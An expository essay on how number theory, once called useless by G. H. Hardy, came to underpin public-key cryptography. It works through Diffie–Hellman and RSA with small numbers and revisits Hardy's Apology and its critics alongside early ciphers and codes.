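# Number theory and public-key cryptography as a case of unforeseen usefulness

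## The problem that public-key cryptography solves

Public-key cryptography is a way of encrypting and signing messages in which each user publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. Its best-known early schemes were based on number theory, the study of whole numbers, especially primes and divisibility. In 1940 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy described number theory as having no practical use. By the mid-1990s those schemes were protecting credit card numbers on the web, and people often cite the case in debates about research funding as proof that curiosity leads to useful results in ways nobody can plan.

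The problem that the mathematics solved was not, at first, a mathematical one. It was a problem of delivery.

### Shared keys and how to deliver them

Encryption turns a readable message into one that an eavesdropper cannot read. In the Caesar cipher, one of the oldest methods, the sender replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, so A becomes D and B becomes E. The number three is the key, and anyone who knows it can both write and read the messages. A spy could guess this key in at most 25 tries. A modern key is much harder to guess because it is a random number of perhaps 128 binary digits, but in conventional encryption the sender and receiver still hold identical copies of a secret key.

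The sender has to get the key to the receiver. The key can't travel over the same line as the message, because if that line were safe, there would be no need for encryption. It has to be sent in advance by another route, such as registered mail or a courier. Diffie and Hellman called this the key distribution problem in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976).

Armies and ministries could manage to distribute secret keys in advance. As van Oorschot points out in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* (2020), they have fixed chains of command and know beforehand who will need to talk to whom. Even so, the burden was heavy. Whitfield Diffie had heard that the US National Security Agency (NSA) owned the biggest printing press in the world, partly for printing keys. A company, however, often wants to talk privately with a stranger the same day, without waiting for a courier to deliver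 a key.

The number of keys also makes secret delivery impractical in a large network. If each of n users shares a separate key with each of the n − 1 others, the network needs n(n − 1)/2 keys, since each key serves two users. For 1,000 users, that is 499,500 keys, and someone must deliver each one in secret. Adding one more user requires another 1,000 deliveries. A million users would need almost 500 billion keys.

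An obvious way to reduce the number of keys is for a central office to share a separate key with each user and connect users to one another, so that 1,000 users need only 1,000 keys. Diffie and Hellman had considered a star-shaped network and thought it inconvenient and less secure. Everyone on such a network has to trust whoever runs the central office.

### Public keys and signatures

They proposed splitting the key in two. Each user's machine generates a matched pair, an enciphering key and a deciphering key. The enciphering key goes into a public directory, and the deciphering key never leaves its owner. Diffie later compared the result to a letter box, where anybody can put a message in but only one person can take it out. Even the sender cannot decipher a message she has just enciphered. A thousand users now need a thousand pairs of keys, and they don't need couriers or any previous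 acquaintance.

A second solution is key agreement, in which two people exchange numbers in the open and each computes the same secret key from them, while an eavesdropper who has heard everything cannot. Diffie–Hellman key exchange works this way. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977, supplies the matched pairs of keys. Public-key operations are slow, so people use either method mainly to set up a shared key without a courier, then encrypt their messages with a fast conventional cipher.

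Public-key cryptography also leaves part of the delivery problem unsolved. A public directory of keys need not be secret, but it must be genuine, because an impostor who replaces someone's key with his own can read messages meant for that person. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which a third party states that a key belongs to a particular name. This again requires a party whom everyone must trust, and van Oorschot counts managing trust between separate organisations among the biggest open problems in network security.

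Public keys also made it possible to prove to a third party who wrote a message, which shared keys cannot do. Diffie and Hellman give the example of a stockbroker and a client. The broker might forge an order from the client to cover up unauthorised trading, or the client might disown a genuine order that lost money. If they share a key, a court cannot tell which of them wrote the order, because either could have. With a digital signature, the signer applies a secret key to the message, and anyone can apply the signer's public key to the result and check that it gives back the message. Only the holder of the secret key could have produced the signature. Because the signature depends on the whole message, nobody can transfer it from one contract to another.

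### One-way functions and trapdoors

All of this requires that nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public key, even though the two are a matched pair. Diffie and Hellman relied on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse.

Password checking is the simplest use of a one-way function. If a computer stores its users' passwords, a thief who copies the list can log in as any of them. The computer can instead store the output of a one-way function applied to each password, then apply the function again at every login and compare the two outputs. A thief who copies the stored outputs can't use them to log in. Diffie and Hellman suggested allowing a million instructions to compute the function, about ten cents' worth of computing in 1976, and wanted reversing it to take 10^30 or more.

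"Infeasible" means that a computation would take too much computing power, which is a weaker claim than "impossible". An opponent with unlimited computing power could break any public-key system by trying every candidate for the secret key, because the public key determines the secret one. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. The cryptographer Yael Kalai, in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Cryptography*, calls their existence an assumption, and the whole field builds on it.

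A plain one-way function is enough for passwords, since nobody needs to get the password back. It is useless on its own for encryption, because the intended reader would find it as hard to reverse as an eavesdropper would. The reader needs a trapdoor, which is secret information that makes the function easy to reverse. Diffie and Hellman compared it to a combination lock. Someone who knows the combination can open in seconds what would take a skilled locksmith hours, but she loses that advantage if she forgets the combination.

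Multiplying primes illustrates this. Anyone can work out that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but someone who starts from 8,633 and looks for its prime factors by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime in order reaches 89 only on the twenty-fourth attempt. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but trying primes in order becomes hopeless. The person who chose the primes already knows them, and RSA uses that knowledge as a trapdoor.

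In 1976 Diffie and Hellman knew exactly what a trapdoor function for encryption had to do, but they had no practical example of one. They did have a promising one-way function without a trapdoor, which came from modular arithmetic.

### Arithmetic with remainders

In modular arithmetic, one divides by a fixed number, the modulus, and keeps only the remainder. A clock uses modulus 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. With modulus 7, the number 17 becomes 3, because 17 = 2 × 7 + 3, and mathematicians write 17 = 3 (mod 7). The Caesar cipher is addition with modulus 26. If the letters are numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, moving X three places gives 23 + 3 = 26, which becomes 0, or A.

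This arithmetic is convenient because taking remainders at any point in a calculation does not change the answer. For instance, 10 × 9 = 90, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Replacing 10 and 9 with their remainders, 3 and 2, also gives 3 × 2 = 6. The numbers therefore stay small, even in calculations with powers that would otherwise have more digits than any computer could store.

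Both Diffie–Hellman and RSA work with powers. Here are the powers of 3 with modulus 7:

| Exponent x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3^x | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 |
| Remainder (mod 7) | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The remainders of the powers of 3 (mod 7) pass through every value from 1 to 6. After reaching 1 they start again from 3, because 1 times 3 is 3. This cycle makes the remainders of huge powers easy to find. For example, 100 is sixteen full cycles of six with 4 left over, so 3^100 has the same remainder as 3^4, which is 4. Some bases have shorter cycles: the powers of 2 (mod 7) go 2, 4, 1 and repeat. Applying two exponents in either order gives the same result, with remainders as with ordinary numbers. Squaring 3 and then raising the result to the fourth power gives 3^8, as does raising 3 to the fourth power and then squaring, and 3^8 is 2 (mod 7).

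With a modulus of 7 anyone can read the table backwards, from the remainder to the exponent. So take the modulus 101 and the base 2, and compute 2^18 by repeated squaring:

- 2^2 = 4
- 2^4 = 4 × 4 = 16
- 2^8 = 16 × 16 = 256 = 54 (mod 101)
- 2^16 = 54 × 54 = 2,916 = 88 (mod 101)
- 2^18 = 88 × 4 = 352 = 49 (mod 101)

That took five multiplications. Now suppose that someone knows only the 49 and wants to find the exponent, which mathematicians call the discrete logarithm of 49. The remainders for exponents 6 to 18 are 64, 27, 54, 7, 14, 28, 56, 11, 22, 44, 88, 75 and 49. They rise and fall irregularly, so a searcher cannot tell from them whether she is getting closer to the right exponent.

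At this size she can try every exponent, but recovering the exponent gets harder much faster than computing the power as the modulus grows. For a well-chosen prime modulus of about 200 binary digits, or 60 decimal ones, Diffie and Hellman counted at most 400 multiplications to compute the power and roughly 10^30 operations to recover the exponent by the best method they knew.

### What depends on these methods in 2026

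The weak point in every such estimate is its reliance on "the best method they knew." On 5 December 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they had always been there. The companies named no algorithm and said that the public faces no immediate threat. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, was blunter. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes him telling people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, a later family of public-key methods. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that a weakened assumption is some way short of a broken system. Still,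 a claim that something is "infeasible to reverse" now needs a date, because it reflects only the methods known at the time.

Nearly every purchase, payment, health record and item of government data that people send online relies on public-key methods, Bryan (2026) writes in *Is public-key encryption in danger of collapse?*. Most users encounter these methods through the padlock in a web browser. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that the padlock means the device is setting up a secure connection. To do this, the browser checks the site's certificate, and the browser and the site's server agree on a key for that one session.

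Messaging works similarly. WhatsApp turned on encryption between users in April 2016, when it had more than a billion of them, and they didn't have to do anything. Many payment cards hold a chip that uses public-key algorithms. Software updates depend on signatures more than on secrecy. The publisher signs an update once, and every phone or laptop can check it against the same public key before installing it. The NSA (2026) urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography (methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers as well as ordinary ones) and warned that the algorithms behind firmware signatures, which are used to verify a device's built-in software, may be difficult to update during the device's working life.

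### Curiosity, mission and money

Cryptographers cite the case as a lesson about research. In the 2023–24 impact report of the research initiative UCNI, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, said that public-key cryptography and digital signatures both "originated from theoretical research". That is true, but "theoretical" describes the content of the work, and the argument about funding is over why people did it.

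Curiosity-driven research is work chosen for its intellectual interest, with no use in mind, while mission-driven research is work chosen because it may solve a stated practical problem. Since the distinction depends on why the work was chosen, how a result is later used is poor evidence of which kind it was. For example, a theorem about primes that someone proved out of curiosity is still curiosity-driven research if a bank finds a use for it two centuries later.

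The source of the money does not settle whether research is mission-driven or curiosity-driven either. The first page of *New Directions in Cryptography* is about remote cash dispensers, computer terminals and the cost to businesses of waiting for keys, which makes the paper mission-driven on any fair reading. Yet it is a theoretical paper, partly funded by the US National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds university research, and those facts alone might suggest curiosity. Diffie and Hellman also closed by inviting others into a "fascinating area", and people who are only solving a client's problem seldom write like that. The same person can have both motives, and a single label for a whole paper may hide one of them.

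The eventual uses of research can have little to do with why it was done or who funded it. Tor, a network that depends on public-key cryptography, hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through a chain of servers. It grew out of work that the US Naval Research Laboratory supported in the 1990s. Its users today include people getting around government censorship, people avoiding advertisers, and some criminals.

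## What Hardy wrote about the uses of number theory

Hardy judged the usefulness of number theory only 37 years before RSA. His claims were more careful than the popular version of them, and one turned out to be roughly right.

Hardy finished *A Mathematician's Apology* in July 1940, when he was 63 and believed his creative life was over. He used "apology" to mean a defence, and wanted to explain why a life spent on mathematics might be worthwhile. The mathematician Alan Cain traces the book's sources and its readers' reactions in *An Annotated Mathematician's Apology* (Hardy and Cain, 2019).

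### The argument of the *Apology*

In section 19, Hardy calls a science useful if its development increases, even indirectly, people's "material well-being and comfort". The pleasure mathematicians take in their work does not count. In section 26 he adds that the benefit must be likely "now or in the comparatively near future". By that definition, a theorem that nobody can use for forty years is useless when its author proves it, even if everyone depends on it later.

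He then divided mathematics into "trivial" and "real". Trivial mathematics includes school arithmetic and algebra, basic calculus and whatever else a good engineer needs. It is useful but, in Hardy's opinion, dull. Real mathematics is the work of people like Fermat, Euler, Gauss and Riemann, which he thought had lasting beauty and was almost wholly useless. This division differs from the one between pure and applied mathematics. Hardy counted Einstein and Dirac as real mathematicians, and he thought relativity and quantum mechanics almost as useless as number theory. He even thought pure mathematics more useful than applied on the whole, because students learn their technique mainly from it.

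In section 14, Hardy argued that practical work does not need Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, because such work involves only comparatively small numbers. He wrote that the nearly 51 million primes below a thousand million are "enough for an engineer".

In section 28, Hardy wrote that, as far as he knew, neither number theory nor relativity served "any warlike purpose", and that anyone was very unlikely to find one "for many years". He had also listed quantum mechanics in an earlier version of the sentence, published in a Cambridge student journal in January 1940. Ballistics and aerodynamics did serve war, but he found them "repulsively ugly and intolerably dull" and refused to call them real mathematics. He concluded that a real mathematician could have a clear conscience.

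Hardy conceded in section 25 that "Time may change all this", a remark that people tend to leave out. Nobody had foreseen, he noted, that physicists would need matrices and groups. He allowed that some highbrow applied mathematics might become useful just as unexpectedly, but he thought the evidence so far pointed the other way. In section 29 he judged his own work by the same standard, writing that no discovery of his had made, or was likely to make, "the least difference to the amenity of the world".

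### A boast or a comfort

Hardy's reputation for boasting owes a lot to a lecture on prime numbers that he gave to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in 1915. He began by conceding that number theory was useless. He said people call a science useful if it tends to make the distribution of wealth more unequal, "or more directly promotes the destruction of human life", and that the theory of primes did neither. He was being sarcastic about what a country at war values. Hardy disliked the First World War and was secretary of the Cambridge branch of the Union of Democratic Control, which was sceptical of it. In the *Apology* he called the sentence about usefulness "a conscious rhetorical flourish" and noted that people had quoted it for and against him several times.

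Cain thinks most later readers have misread Hardy. He lists twenty quotations in which writers report that Hardy took pride in being useless, hoped nobody would ever apply his work, or thought mathematics had to be useless to be beautiful. Cain replies that Hardy regarded the link between beauty and uselessness as a fact that might have been otherwise. Section 21 supports Cain. Hardy wrote there that if number theory could serve any "practical and obviously honourable purpose", no mathematician would be so foolish as to regret it. He took comfort in its uselessness because he thought a science so remote from ordinary life could not help anyone to kill. Cain attributes Hardy's mistake about war to a pacifist's optimism about how likely military uses were and how soon they would come.

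In that section, Hardy was defending Gauss against the same charge. He had heard that Gauss called number theory the queen of mathematics because of its "supreme uselessness", but he could not find the quotation. Cain traced it to an early biography of Gauss, which calls number theory the queen of mathematics but does not mention uselessness. In the biography, the queen often stoops to serve astronomy and other natural sciences.

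Some of the readers who heard pride in Hardy's words are more mistaken than others. The mathematician David Mumford, one of the twenty, wrote that Hardy boasted that his work could never be used, but Hardy had written only that a use was not likely. Michael Atiyah, another mathematician, wrote that Hardy boasted of never having done anything remotely useful, and that he would be discomforted to know that bank security codes now rely on primes. The supposed boast is close to Hardy's own words, but he wrote them while wondering whether his life had been trivial, which would be an odd time to boast. Atiyah's claim about Hardy's discomfort is a guess, and section 21 counts against it.

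Levinson (1970), in *Coding Theory*, has a better case. He wrote that Hardy "exults" in the uselessness of number theory, which is close to Hardy's own word in the passage Levinson quoted, where Hardy says mathematicians may be justified in "rejoicing" that their science is remote enough to stay "gentle and clean". Hardy also wrote that Euclidean geometry is "useful in so far as it is dull", which sounds more like a rule than a coincidence. Cain is right about the logic of the book, but his twenty writers did not invent its tone. The simplified version is also nearly as old as the *Apology*. In a 1942 extract in MacTutor's *Reviews of G H Hardy's Apology* (2020), the historian I. Bernard Cohen credits Hardy with a "famous dictum that all good mathematics is useless".

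### Whether number theory was harmless

Cain thinks Hardy's error about war has no bearing on his views about beauty. That seems right, but the error matters a good deal for Hardy's clear conscience, which depended on number theory having no use. In *Hardy's deep sigh*, Skovsmose (2024) criticizes this part of the argument, which he calls the "thesis of innocence". It holds that science does both good and evil, while real mathematics does neither because it has no use. The only evidence for the thesis was that nobody had yet found a use for real mathematics. Cryptography is now an indispensable part of military technology, so number theory, in Skovsmose's words, "forfeits all claim to be harmless and innocent".

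Skovsmose mistakenly describes Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper as if its security rested on factoring. Their key exchange relied on discrete logarithms, and factoring came in with RSA a year later. His conclusion doesn't depend on this error, but his claim that number theory can be harmful "in just the same way as ballistics" is harder to accept. A gunner's range table is for aiming guns, whereas the mathematics of a cipher is the same whether it hides an order to attack or a patient's medical records.

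The philosopher C. D. Broad and the novelist C. P. Snow had already raised a similar objection after reading Hardy's manuscript. They told him that he was too obsessed with war when he weighed the good that science does against the evil. Hardy agreed in a note at the end of the book, writing that even if every war killed ten million people, science would still have lengthened the average life. A number theorist could use that argument today to claim to have done more good than harm, though this is a weaker claim than having done no harm.

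Skovsmose separates Hardy's thesis from the "doctrine of neutrality", the habit of treating all mathematics as if it raised no ethical questions. He sees it in university courses that teach calculus, algebra and probability without discussing what people do with them. Hardy did not share this habit. He thought that some mathematics served war, and the question troubled him enough that he sought an answer. His answer depended on a fact about the world and failed when that fact changed. The doctrine of neutrality has outlived his thesis, perhaps because few people state it as a claim or defend it with evidence.

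### Factoring and ciphers before 1940

Hardy could have found hints of a use for number theory in print. In *The Principles of Science* (1874), the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons asked which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. Multiplying them had taken him a few minutes, but he expected that factoring the product would take a good computer, which then meant a person, many weeks.

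About a century before RSA, Jevons described the one-way function on which it relies. He had no use for it in mind. His subject was scientific reasoning, and he chose the example because he thought working out laws from observations was hard in the same way. He mentioned in passing that breaking a cipher is harder than writing in one, but it did not occur to him to build a cipher from the multiplication.

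He also overestimated the difficulty. Fermat had found a shortcut more than two centuries earlier, which is to look for a square number that exceeds the target by another square. The first square above Jevons's number is that of 92,825, which does not work. Trying each later number in turn, one succeeds on the fifty-sixth attempt:

- 92,880² − 8,616,460,799 = 10,233,601 = 3,199²
- 92,880 − 3,199 = 89,681
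- 92,880 + 3,199 = 96,079

Those are the two primes. A patient person could do this by hand in a day. The shortcut is quick here only because Jevons happened to choose primes fairly close together.

Lester Hill, who taught mathematics at Hunter College in New York, put modular arithmetic to work in a cipher. Hill (1929), in *Cryptography in an Algebraic Alphabet*, treated letters as numbers that one can add and multiply. Hill numbered them from 0 to 25, in any order, and worked with modulus 26. His cipher uses this arithmetic to mix several letters together. Suppose that A is 0, B is 1 and so on, and that the key is the four numbers 3, 3, 2 and 5. To encipher HI, which is 7 and 8, the sender computes:

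- 3 × 7 + 3 × 8 = 45 = 19 (mod 26), which is T
- 2 × 7 + 5 × 8 = 54 = 2 (mod 26), which is C

HI becomes TC. Each letter of the result depends on both letters of the original, so counting how often single letters occur, the usual way to break simpler ciphers, gives an eavesdropper little help. The receiver undoes the mixing with a second set of numbers, here 15, 17, 20 and 9.

Some keys fail because they encrypt different messages the same way. For example, multiplying by 2 turns both A (0) and N (13) into A, because 2 × 13 = 26 ≡ 0 (mod 26), so the receiver could not tell which letter the sender meant. A key of four numbers works only if the product of the first and fourth, minus the product of the second and third, shares no factor with 26 other than 1. Here the result is 15 − 6 = 9, so the key works.

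According to Rubin's *The Hill Cipher*, Jack Levine invented a similar cipher before Hill did. Levine devised it in 1924, when he was 17, and published it two years later in a pulp detective magazine.

Armies use ciphers, so if Hardy's claim is read literally, Hill's cipher had given number theory a warlike purpose eleven years before Hardy denied that it had one. Hardy would probably have answered that remainders and common factors are school arithmetic, and therefore trivial. That answer is reasonable, since Hill's cipher uses nothing that Hardy would have called deep. The cipher also requires a shared secret key, so it did not help with the key distribution problem.

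A more damaging example for Hardy, still secret at the time, came from group theory rather than number theory. At the end of 1932 Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, worked out the internal wiring of the German army's Enigma cipher machine using the theory of permutations, or rearrangements of a set of objects. German operators began each message by enciphering a three-letter setting twice, so the first and fourth letters of the message stood for the same unknown letter. With enough messages from one day, Rejewski could list which fourth letter went with each first letter. The list was a permutation of the alphabet, and he could break it into cycles by following one letter to the next until he returned to the first.

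Enigma had a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters, which greatly increased the number of possible settings. But these swaps only relabel the permutation, and by a standard theorem, relabelling doesn't change the lengths of the cycles. Rejewski could therefore study the rotors separately from the plugboard. He solved for the wiring using this separation and key settings that French intelligence had bought from a German official. The Poles shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. When Hardy signed his preface a year later, British codebreakers were already reading some Enigma messages.

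Hardy's claim that "real mathematics has no effects on war" was therefore false when he published it, if group theory is real mathematics, and he did include modern algebra in his list of useless subjects. He had no way of knowing the claim was false, but the connection between algebra and ciphers was visible without access to secrets. The American algebraist A. A. Albert, who described ciphers in the language of modern algebra during the war, wrote in the first line of *Some mathematical aspects of cryptography* that connecting the two subjects "is not new".

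### Radio and error-correcting codes

The Dutch physicist Balthasar van der Pol answered Hardy in a lecture to Danish engineers in January 1953. In the Hungarian text of the lecture, *Rádiótechnika és számelmélet* (van der Pol, 1959), he hesitated to quote a man who could no longer reply, and then argued that radio and physics had reached a stage where they could use number theory.

His clearest example concerns unwanted tones. If two signals with frequencies a and b enter a typical radio detector together, the output also contains sums and differences of multiples of a and b. When a and b are whole numbers, the possible frequencies are exactly the multiples of their greatest common divisor. Frequencies of 16 and 20 give only multiples of 4, while 23 and 28, which share no factor greater than 1, give every whole number. An engineer can therefore use the width of a band to work out how many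 of these tones will fall in it, wherever the band lies in the spectrum.

Another example comes from crystals. When physicists number the X-ray reflections from certain cubic crystals, the seventh and fifteenth are missing. Number theorists know 7 and 15 as the first two numbers that are not the sum of three squares or fewer. (The number 7 needs four: 4 + 1 + 1 + 1.)

Van der Pol also mentioned partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum of whole numbers. The number 6, for example, has eleven. Physicists had begun to use the way the number of partitions grows, for large numbers, in the theory of how crystals form. Hardy and the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had worked out that growth together, and an extract from their paper, in Hardy's handwriting, decorated the dust jacket of the *Apology*. Much earlier, in 1908, Hardy had answered a mathematical question from a geneticist.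 His answer, which he thought very simple, became the Hardy–Weinberg law of population genetics.

Much of this is weak evidence by Hardy's own test. Knowing why a reflection is missing does not make anyone more comfortable, and engineers had built radios and televisions without consulting number theorists. Van der Pol also said that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had told him the United States treated research on the zeta function, a central tool in the study of primes, as a security matter during the war. That would be directly relevant to Hardy's claim about war, but it is second-hand and includes nothing about what anyone did with the research.

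Levinson set aside relativity and quantum mechanics, because Hardy was no expert in them, and looked for a case from pure mathematics in which the theory itself was used to solve a practical problem. He found it in error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a message after noise has flipped some of its 0s and 1s. The sender adds check digits to the message. In a method that Richard Hamming published in 1950, adding four check digits to eleven message digits lets the receiver correct a single error anywhere in the fifteen.

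Correcting up to three errors in fifteen digits requires ten check digits for five message digits, as well as more advanced mathematics. Levinson treats each group of four binary digits as a member of a finite field, which is a finite set whose members can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided (except by zero) to give another member of the set. This field has sixteen members, and he builds it with polynomials that Gauss had studied. The sender chooses the check digits so that the whole message, written as a polynomial, is divisible by a fixed polynomial. If noise changes up to three digits, the receiver can work out which ones changed.

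Mathematicians found these codes around 1960, but the codes would have had little practical value if an engineer, W. W. Peterson, had not discovered an efficient way to decode them. Some other codes use quadratic reciprocity, a result about the remainders of squares that Hardy considered one of the most beautiful in mathematics. Levinson, whose paper was partly funded by the US Office of Naval Research, observed that in some applied fields pure mathematics only reassures people that a solution exists, whereas here engineers used it to work out what to build. But Cain points out that the theory of these codes only began to develop after Hardy died in 1947, so Levinson refuted Hardy's expectations without showing that Hardy had overlooked anything.

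### Which prediction failed

Hardy's prediction about timing held up better than its reputation suggests. He thought a warlike use of number theory very unlikely "for many years". Leaving aside Hill's cipher, the first substantial uses came twenty or thirty years later, with the codes of about 1960 and public-key cryptography in the 1970s. He was less accurate about relativity if the atomic bombs of 1945 count as an application of it, as Skovsmose holds, though their designers relied much more on nuclear physics.

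Hardy was wrong in his other prediction, that only "commonplace and dull" mathematics would count in practical life. Eric Neville, who reviewed the *Apology* in 1941, already suspected him of underestimating how much real mathematics had found a use, and gave examples from geometry. Hardy could have replied that any mathematics with a use must be trivial, but he could not have said this of RSA, which rests on theorems of Fermat and Euler, because he had named both as real mathematicians.

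Hardy's remark about the engineer in section 14 may explain his mistake. He assumed that practical people use numbers to measure things, and no measurement needs a prime with hundreds of digits. Cryptography uses primes to keep secrets, and a small prime would be too easy to find, so a cryptographer needs the large primes that Hardy thought an engineer could be "perfectly happy without". Jevons had noticed in 1874 that large numbers are hard to factor, and Hill had used remainders for secrecy in 1929, but neither man connected the two ideas. Hardy was in no better position to do so in 1940, when nobody had a machine that could multiply such numbers instantly or a reason to send secrets to strangers by wire.

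## The theorems inside Diffie–Hellman and RSA

By the mid-1970s the necessary computers existed, and companies were starting to want a way for strangers to communicate secretly. Diffie–Hellman and RSA met this need, and both are short enough to work through with small numbers. Working through them shows which theorems each one uses and why. Diffie–Hellman uses surprisingly little number theory.

### Diffie–Hellman with a modulus of 23

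Alice and Bob want to agree on a secret number over a line that anyone can listen to. They choose a prime modulus, 23, and a base, 5, and don't mind who hears them. Then they do the following:

- Alice picks a secret exponent, 6, computes 5^6 = 15,625 = 8 (mod 23) and sends 8 to Bob.
- Bob picks a secret exponent, 15, computes 5^15 = 19 (mod 23) and sends 19 to Alice.
- Alice raises Bob's number to her own exponent and gets 19^6 = 2 (mod 23).
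- Bob raises Alice's number to his own exponent and gets 8^15 = 2 (mod 23).

Both now have the number 2, which neither of them sent. The results agree because Alice computed (5^15)^6 and Bob computed (5^6)^15, which both equal 5^90. The powers of 5 (mod 23) repeat every 22 steps, and 90 = 4 × 22 + 2, so 5^90 = 5^2 = 25 = 2 (mod 23).

An eavesdropper, Eve, has heard 23, 5, 8 and 19. If she multiplies the two numbers that Alice and Bob exchanged, she gets 8 × 19 = 152 = 14 (mod 23). This is 5^21, because multiplying powers adds their exponents, here 6 and 15, but she needs the product of the exponents. The obvious way to get it is to find one of the exponents by solving 5^x = 8 (mod 23), where x is called a discrete logarithm. Here she can list the powers of 5, which begin 5, 2, 10, 4, 20, 8, and stop at the sixth. She then raises 19 to the sixth power, just as Alice did.

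The base 5 was chosen because its powers pass through all 22 remainders from 1 to 22 before they repeat. Mathematicians call such a base a primitive root. The powers of 2 reach only 11 of these remainders. A base of 22 would be much worse, because its powers alternate between 22 and 1. Alice and Bob would still agree on a key, but Eve would need at most two guesses to find it.

In Diffie and Hellman's version, each user puts a number like Alice's 8 in a public file, next to a name and address. Alice can then look up Bob's number and compute their shared key without a live exchange. But neither of them can choose the key, so the method cannot send a message by itself.

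### RSA with the numbers of 1978

RSA does carry messages. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published it in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1978), with an example that a patient reader can check on paper. Bob makes his keys from two primes, 47 and 59:

- He multiplies them to get the modulus, n = 47 × 59 = 2,773.
- He subtracts 1 from each and multiplies again: 46 × 58 = 2,668. This number stays secret.
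- He picks a secret exponent d that shares no factor with 2,668 except 1. Here d = 157.
- He looks for a public exponent e such that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2,668.

He finds e with Euclid's algorithm, which computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated division:

- 2,668 = 16 × 157 + 156
- 157 = 1 × 156 + 1

The last remainder is 1, so 1 is the greatest common divisor of 2,668 and 157. Bob then works backwards through the steps. The second line gives 1 = 157 − 156. Replacing 156 with 2,668 − 16 × 157 gives 1 = 17 × 157 − 2,668. Since 17 × 157 is one more than 2,668, e = 17. Even with a modulus of 200 digits, the method takes fewer than 1,330 divisions.

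Bob publishes 17 and 2,773 and keeps 157 secret. Most software today works in the opposite order, starting from a fixed public exponent (usually 65,537) and computing the secret exponent from it.

To write to Bob, Alice turns letters into numbers, with 00 for a blank, 01 for A and so on up to 26 for Z, and takes them two at a time. The message in the 1978 paper is ITS ALL GREEK TO ME, adapted from *Julius Caesar*. Its first block, IT, becomes 0920. Alice raises 920 to the power 17 (mod 2,773) by repeated squaring:

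- 920^2 = 846,400 = 635
- 920^4 = 635^2 = 403,225 = 1,140
- 920^8 = 1,140^2 = 1,299,600 = 1,836
- 920^16 = 1,836^2 = 3,370,896 = 1,701
- 920^17 = 1,701 × 920 = 1,564,920 = 948

She sends 948. Bob raises it to the power 157, which he splits into 128 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 1. Seven squarings give him every power he needs:

| Exponent x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
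| 948^x (mod 2,773) | 948 | 252 | 2,498 | 754 | 51 | 2,601 | 1,854 | 1,569 |

He multiplies the entries for 128, 16, 8, 4 and 1, keeping only remainders:

- 1,569 × 51 = 2,375
- 2,375 × 754 = 2,165
- 2,165 × 2,498 = 820
- 820 × 948 = 920

The result is 0920, or IT.

This example has another weakness besides its small primes. The pair IT always becomes 948, and there are only 27 × 27 = 729 pairs of symbols, so Eve could encrypt them all with Bob's public key and make a dictionary. Longer blocks make the dictionary too big to compile, but she could still test a guess at a whole message by encrypting it. Modern versions of RSA therefore mix random digits into each block before encryption.

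### Why decryption gives back the message

Raising a message M to the power 17 and then to the power 157 gives M^2,669, since 17 × 157 = 2,669. It isn't obvious that this should return the original message, which requires M^2,669 = M (mod 2,773) for every M.

The reason is Fermat's little theorem. If p is a prime that does not divide M, then M^(p−1) = 1 (mod p). For example, 3^6 = 1 (mod 7). Multiplying each of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 by 3 and taking remainders mod 7 gives 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4. These are the same six numbers in another order, so their product is unchanged (mod 7). But multiplying each of the six numbers by 3 also multiplies their product by 3^6. Since 7 does not divide the product, we can cancel it, which leaves 3^6 = 1 (mod 7). The same argument works for any prime p and any M that p does not divide.

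Euler extended the theorem to moduli that are not prime. He counted the numbers from 1 to n that share no factor with n except 1, a count called the totient and written φ(n). If M shares no factor with n, then M^φ(n) = 1 (mod n). The proof is much the same shuffling argument, applied only to the numbers in the count. When n is the product of two primes p and q, the count is easy. Of the numbers from 1 to pq, q are multiples of p, p are multiples of q, and pq itself is both. That leaves pq − p − q + 1, which equals (p − 1)(q − 1). For Bob's modulus it is 2,773 − 47 − 59 + 1 = 2,668, the secret number from which he computed his exponents.

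Bob chose e and d so that ed = 1 + kφ(n) for some whole number k, which in the example is 1. So

M^(ed) = M × (M^φ(n))^k = M × 1 = M (mod n).

This proof has a gap, because Euler's theorem requires M to share no factor with n. Of the 2,773 possible messages, 105 do share one. An example is the letter pair GE, which is encoded as 0705, since 705 = 15 × 47 and 47 is a factor of n.

Treating the two primes separately closes the gap. If 47 does not divide M, Fermat's theorem gives M^46 = 1 (mod 47). Since 2,668 is a multiple of 46, M^2,668 = 1 (mod 47), and so M^2,669 = M (mod 47). If 47 does divide M, then M and M^2,669 both leave a remainder of 0, so they are again equal (mod 47). The same reasoning works for 59. The difference between M^2,669 and M is therefore a multiple of both 47 and 59, and since these are different primes, it is a multiple of 2,773. M is less than 2,773, so dividing M^2,669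 by 2,773 leaves a remainder of M. Rivest and colleagues give the general form of this argument and thank Richard Schroeppel for suggesting it as an improvement on their earlier proof.

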